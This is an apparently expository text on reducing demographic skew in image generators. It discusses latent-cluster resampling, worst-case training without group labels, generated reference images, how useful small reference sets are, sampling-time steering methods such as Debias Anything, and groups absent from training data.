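Without labels, a developer can look for structure in the images and sample the rare kinds of image more often. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) did this for face detection. Its detector shares part of its network with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and reconstructs the image from them. During training, images with unusual features are more likely to enter each batch. The method improved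 overall performance and reduced the differences between groups on a benchmark designed to reveal demographic bias. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) later applied it to facial expressions.

Success with a detector does not carry over directly to an image generator. A detector that trains on more unusual faces gets better at detecting them, and how often they appeared doesn't otherwise matter. In a generator without prompts, how often a kind of face is sampled during training determines how often the model generates it. Oversampling unusual faces would therefore also produce more faces with sunglasses, odd lighting or a hand in front of the mouth.

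Sampling equally from clusters of images can also fail to balance demographic groups, because each group's share depends on how many clusters it fills. Two clusters that match groups A and B exactly would give a 50/50 split. But if the larger group is divided among eight clusters and the smaller one between two, the split is 80/20. If the images are clustered by background instead and group A makes up 90% of each cluster, the skew does not change.

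In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025) generated 2,000 images for the prompt "A face of a person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and divided the network's internal features into two clusters to test how well they matched gender. The clusters did not match CLIP's gender labels. After the researchers trained a small network to translate the features into CLIP's image embeddings, gender did form clear clusters, but race and age remained mixed up with each other and with gender. This overlap is to be expected, since every gender includes people of all ages and races.

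Their method then steers the sampler towards a balanced mix of clusters, without changing the training data. To capture finer differences, it splits large clusters further and gives each final cluster a weight of 1 / (d + 1), where d is the number of times it has been split off from a larger one. The lower weights partly offset the extra clusters that splitting creates, but not reliably. Suppose women form one undivided cluster and men form a cluster that splits in two. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so women and men each get half of the images. If the men's cluster splits in three instead, women get only 40%.

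Nobody appears to have published a diffusion model trained with Amini and colleagues' resampling method to correct demographic skew. A developer who tried it would need labels for at least a sample of images to learn which groups the clusters contain, and could then simply choose a target share for each group.

### Training for the worst case

Another approach tries to protect groups without identifying them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, start from the observation that a model trained to minimise the average loss can neglect a small group. They instead minimise the highest average loss over all distributions Q that are close enough to the training distribution P:

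min over θ, max over Q: E_Q[ℓ(θ; x)], where E_P[ (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² ] ≤ r

The limit r determines how far Q may move from P. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the data, then r = (1/α − 1)² is large enough for Q to consist of that group alone. This gives an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but does need a lower bound on α.

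In practice, training minimises

E_P[ max(0, ℓ(θ; x) − η)² ]

Examples with a loss below the threshold η have no effect, and examples above it have more influence the higher their loss. The developer can tune η as a hyperparameter.

Hashimoto and colleagues tried this on a text autocomplete system trained without group labels on about 366,000 tweets, some of them in African-American English. Among people typing tweets in African-American English, the system's average rating rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would continue to use it rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly among people typing tweets in Standard American English.

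This improves predictions for a neglected group, which is different from generating that group more often, but the two are connected in a diffusion model. For the indistinct noised image in the 90/10 example, the ordinary prediction gives a weight of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. This weighting adds 81 times as much squared error for images from B as for images from A. Minimising the larger of the two errors moves the prediction to the midpoint between the groups, as a 50/50 target requires.

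Worst-case training works only if the groups are otherwise equally hard to denoise. If photographs of the majority group contain more fine detail, their loss is higher whatever the groups' proportions, and worst-case training would favour that group. The final proportions would then depend on which images are hard to denoise rather than on the developer's choice.

Noise in the data is a more serious difficulty because the limit r is larger than it needs to be. For a group with a 10% share, r = 9 would already allow Q to consist of that group alone, but the formula gives 81. With that limit, Q can put all its weight on the hardest 1.2% of the images. In a dataset of 40,000, that is fewer than 500 images, which could all be corrupted files, crowded scenes or drawings mistaken for photographs. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a tighter bound for a finite dataset: the average loss of the worst-off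 group is no higher than the average loss over the hardest Nα of the N images. That would be 4,000 images here, but they would not necessarily come from group B.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data loosen their bound considerably and that the minorities their method protects may not be the demographic groups that suffer from bias. They consider it an open question whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) calls this kind of objective overly pessimistic because it prepares the model for implausible cases.

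Hong, Yao and colleagues found similar training losses for common and rare classes, so high losses may not identify minorities at all in image generation.

A diffusion version of worst-case training exists, but it needs group labels. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a running average of the loss for every group at every noise level. At each noise level, the network trains on the group with the highest average. Comparing groups separately at each level is sensible, because the amount of noise usually affects the loss far more than the group does. The network also receives the group as an input, so the method aims at equal quality across groups and lets the user choose their proportions in the output. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a worst-case objective without groups, but its purpose is to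 make the network more tolerant of differences between the noised images it receives in training and those it receives when generating. Nobody appears to have trained a diffusion model with the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which needs no group labels, and counted the groups in its output.

### Generated reference images

Since text-to-image models can generate people on request, a developer might ask one for a balanced reference set. Kim and colleagues tested whether such images would be good enough. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion for "a photo of man" and 500 for "a photo of woman", resized them, and compared them with the balanced pool of FFHQ faces. To make the scores comparable, they used 1,000 images for every method:

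| Images | FID on 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 95.63 |
| Model trained only on the 5,000 real reference images | 21.87 |
| Half from each of these | 43.57 |
| Noise-dependent weighting | 20.39 |

The generated set had the right gender split but was still by far the worst match. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to traits that the prompts left open, such as age and race, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In the FFHQ experiments described earlier, going from balanced data to 80% women seemed to raise FID by less than two points, so demographic differences alone would hardly account for 74. FFHQ consists of closely cropped, aligned faces, while the prompt "a photo of man" can produce a whole body in almost any style. The test shows that these images were a poor reference for FFHQ, but not how much each of these differences contributed.

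The researchers got the combined score of 43.57 by mixing finished images, as a rough approximation of training on both sources. They did not train a diffusion model on the generated images or use them to estimate weights.

The wording of the prompt also affects the proportions. Teo and colleagues studied faces that Stable Diffusion generated from four neutral prompts. With "A photo with the face of a person", 54.8% of the faces were women. Changing "a person" to "one person" lowered the share to 22.6%, and changing it to "an individual" lowered it to 18.6%. A developer who relied on a neutral prompt to produce a representative set would get very different targets from nearly identical wordings.

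Naming the group in the prompt solves this for one attribute. But a discriminator could recognise generated images by their small artefacts, much as it could recognise survey photographs by their plain backgrounds. It would then give nearly all the real photographs weights close to zero.

The developer could avoid this by generating both sets of images, one with the target proportions and one with the skewed ones. The sets would then have the same artefacts and differ only in their group shares. The discriminator would in effect become a group classifier trained on generated faces, so this is a roundabout way of using stated proportions and labels. The discriminator's errors on real photographs would weaken the correction, just as other label errors would.

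### What a small reference set is worth

These substitutes are attractive because a good reference set is expensive, but even a small one can be useful. A random sample of 500 images from the target distribution estimates one group's share to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within one point would take about 9,600 images.

The same 500 images give a poor estimate of the density ratio, as the small gains in the FFHQ experiments suggest. The discriminator has to learn from them which of many visible differences matter, whereas estimating a group's share requires only one number.

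A developer with a small reference set should therefore probably label it by hand, estimate the group shares, and weight the skewed dataset by group. If the true target is 50/50, sampling error in the reference set would usually leave the model between 46/54 and 54/46, as long as the labels in the skewed dataset are accurate. The same images also provide estimates for age, skin tone and other attributes, each to within about four percentage points. Rare combinations of attributes are harder to estimate because they appear in too few images.

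When the target is the population of a particular country, census figures may already give each demographic group's share, so reference images may not be needed to estimate it. Images are more useful for properties that no census covers, such as hairstyles, clothing and poses. They also let the developer check whether the people within each group look representative, which a developer using only group weights has to assume.

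### Changing the sampler instead

Several recent methods need no reference images because they leave the trained model unchanged and steer it while it generates. *Debias Anything* (D'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lists 13 earlier methods for diffusion models. Seven need labelled data, reference images or a classifier trained for the attribute, five need none of these, and score guidance (Tiwary and colleagues) has one version of each kind. The version of score guidance without reference images mostly works less well.

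In their own method, the user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of an old person", and states its target share:

1. A pre-trained image-text encoder turns each description and a neutral sentence into embeddings. The difference between them gives a direction for that group.
2. A small extra network estimates the embedding of the finished image from the generator's internal features. Developers train it once for each generator, without labels.
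3. At every sampling step, the method assigns each image in the batch to a group so that the assignments match the target shares. It chooses the assignment that requires the least change.
4. It pushes each image towards its assigned group.

The method matched or came close to the best fairness scores for every attribute tested on celebrity faces. Steering also reduced variety. In the examples shown, the fairness correction alone made every face look straight at the camera, so the researchers added another term that pushes images towards less common results.

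*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* changes the prompt embedding during sampling. At intermediate steps, it estimates the finished image, uses CLIP to compare it with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person", and adjusts the embedding accordingly. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 images for each of six professions, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.54 to 0.13. For a single prompt, that would mean the gender split changed from about 88/12 to 59/41.

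Neither method solves the identification problem. The user still specifies the target, and the image-text encoder defines what each group looks like, including any stereotypes it has learned. The method of Vardhana and colleagues needs no description of the groups, but it assumes that the clusters it finds should have particular shares.

Steering is more practical than reweighting for a developer who cannot retrain a model, and it allows a different target for each prompt. But it adds computation every time the model generates images and, like prompt rewriting, leaves the skew in the model itself.

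### People who are not in the data

However a developer arrives at the weights, they cannot supply people who are missing from the data.

When a whole labelled group is missing, the developer will notice, because the formula for its weight divides by zero. Gaps within a group are easier to miss. If the women in a dataset include no wheelchair users, the share of women can still be correct, and every test based on gender labels will pass. Clustering and worst-case training cannot reveal the gap either, because both use only the images in the dataset.

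A text-to-image model may still draw a woman in a wheelchair by combining what it learned from pictures of women with what it learned from pictures of men in wheelchairs. Steering can make such combinations more likely. But the resulting image may get details wrong that photographs of real women in wheelchairs would have shown, and the developer has to collect those photographs to correct the errors.
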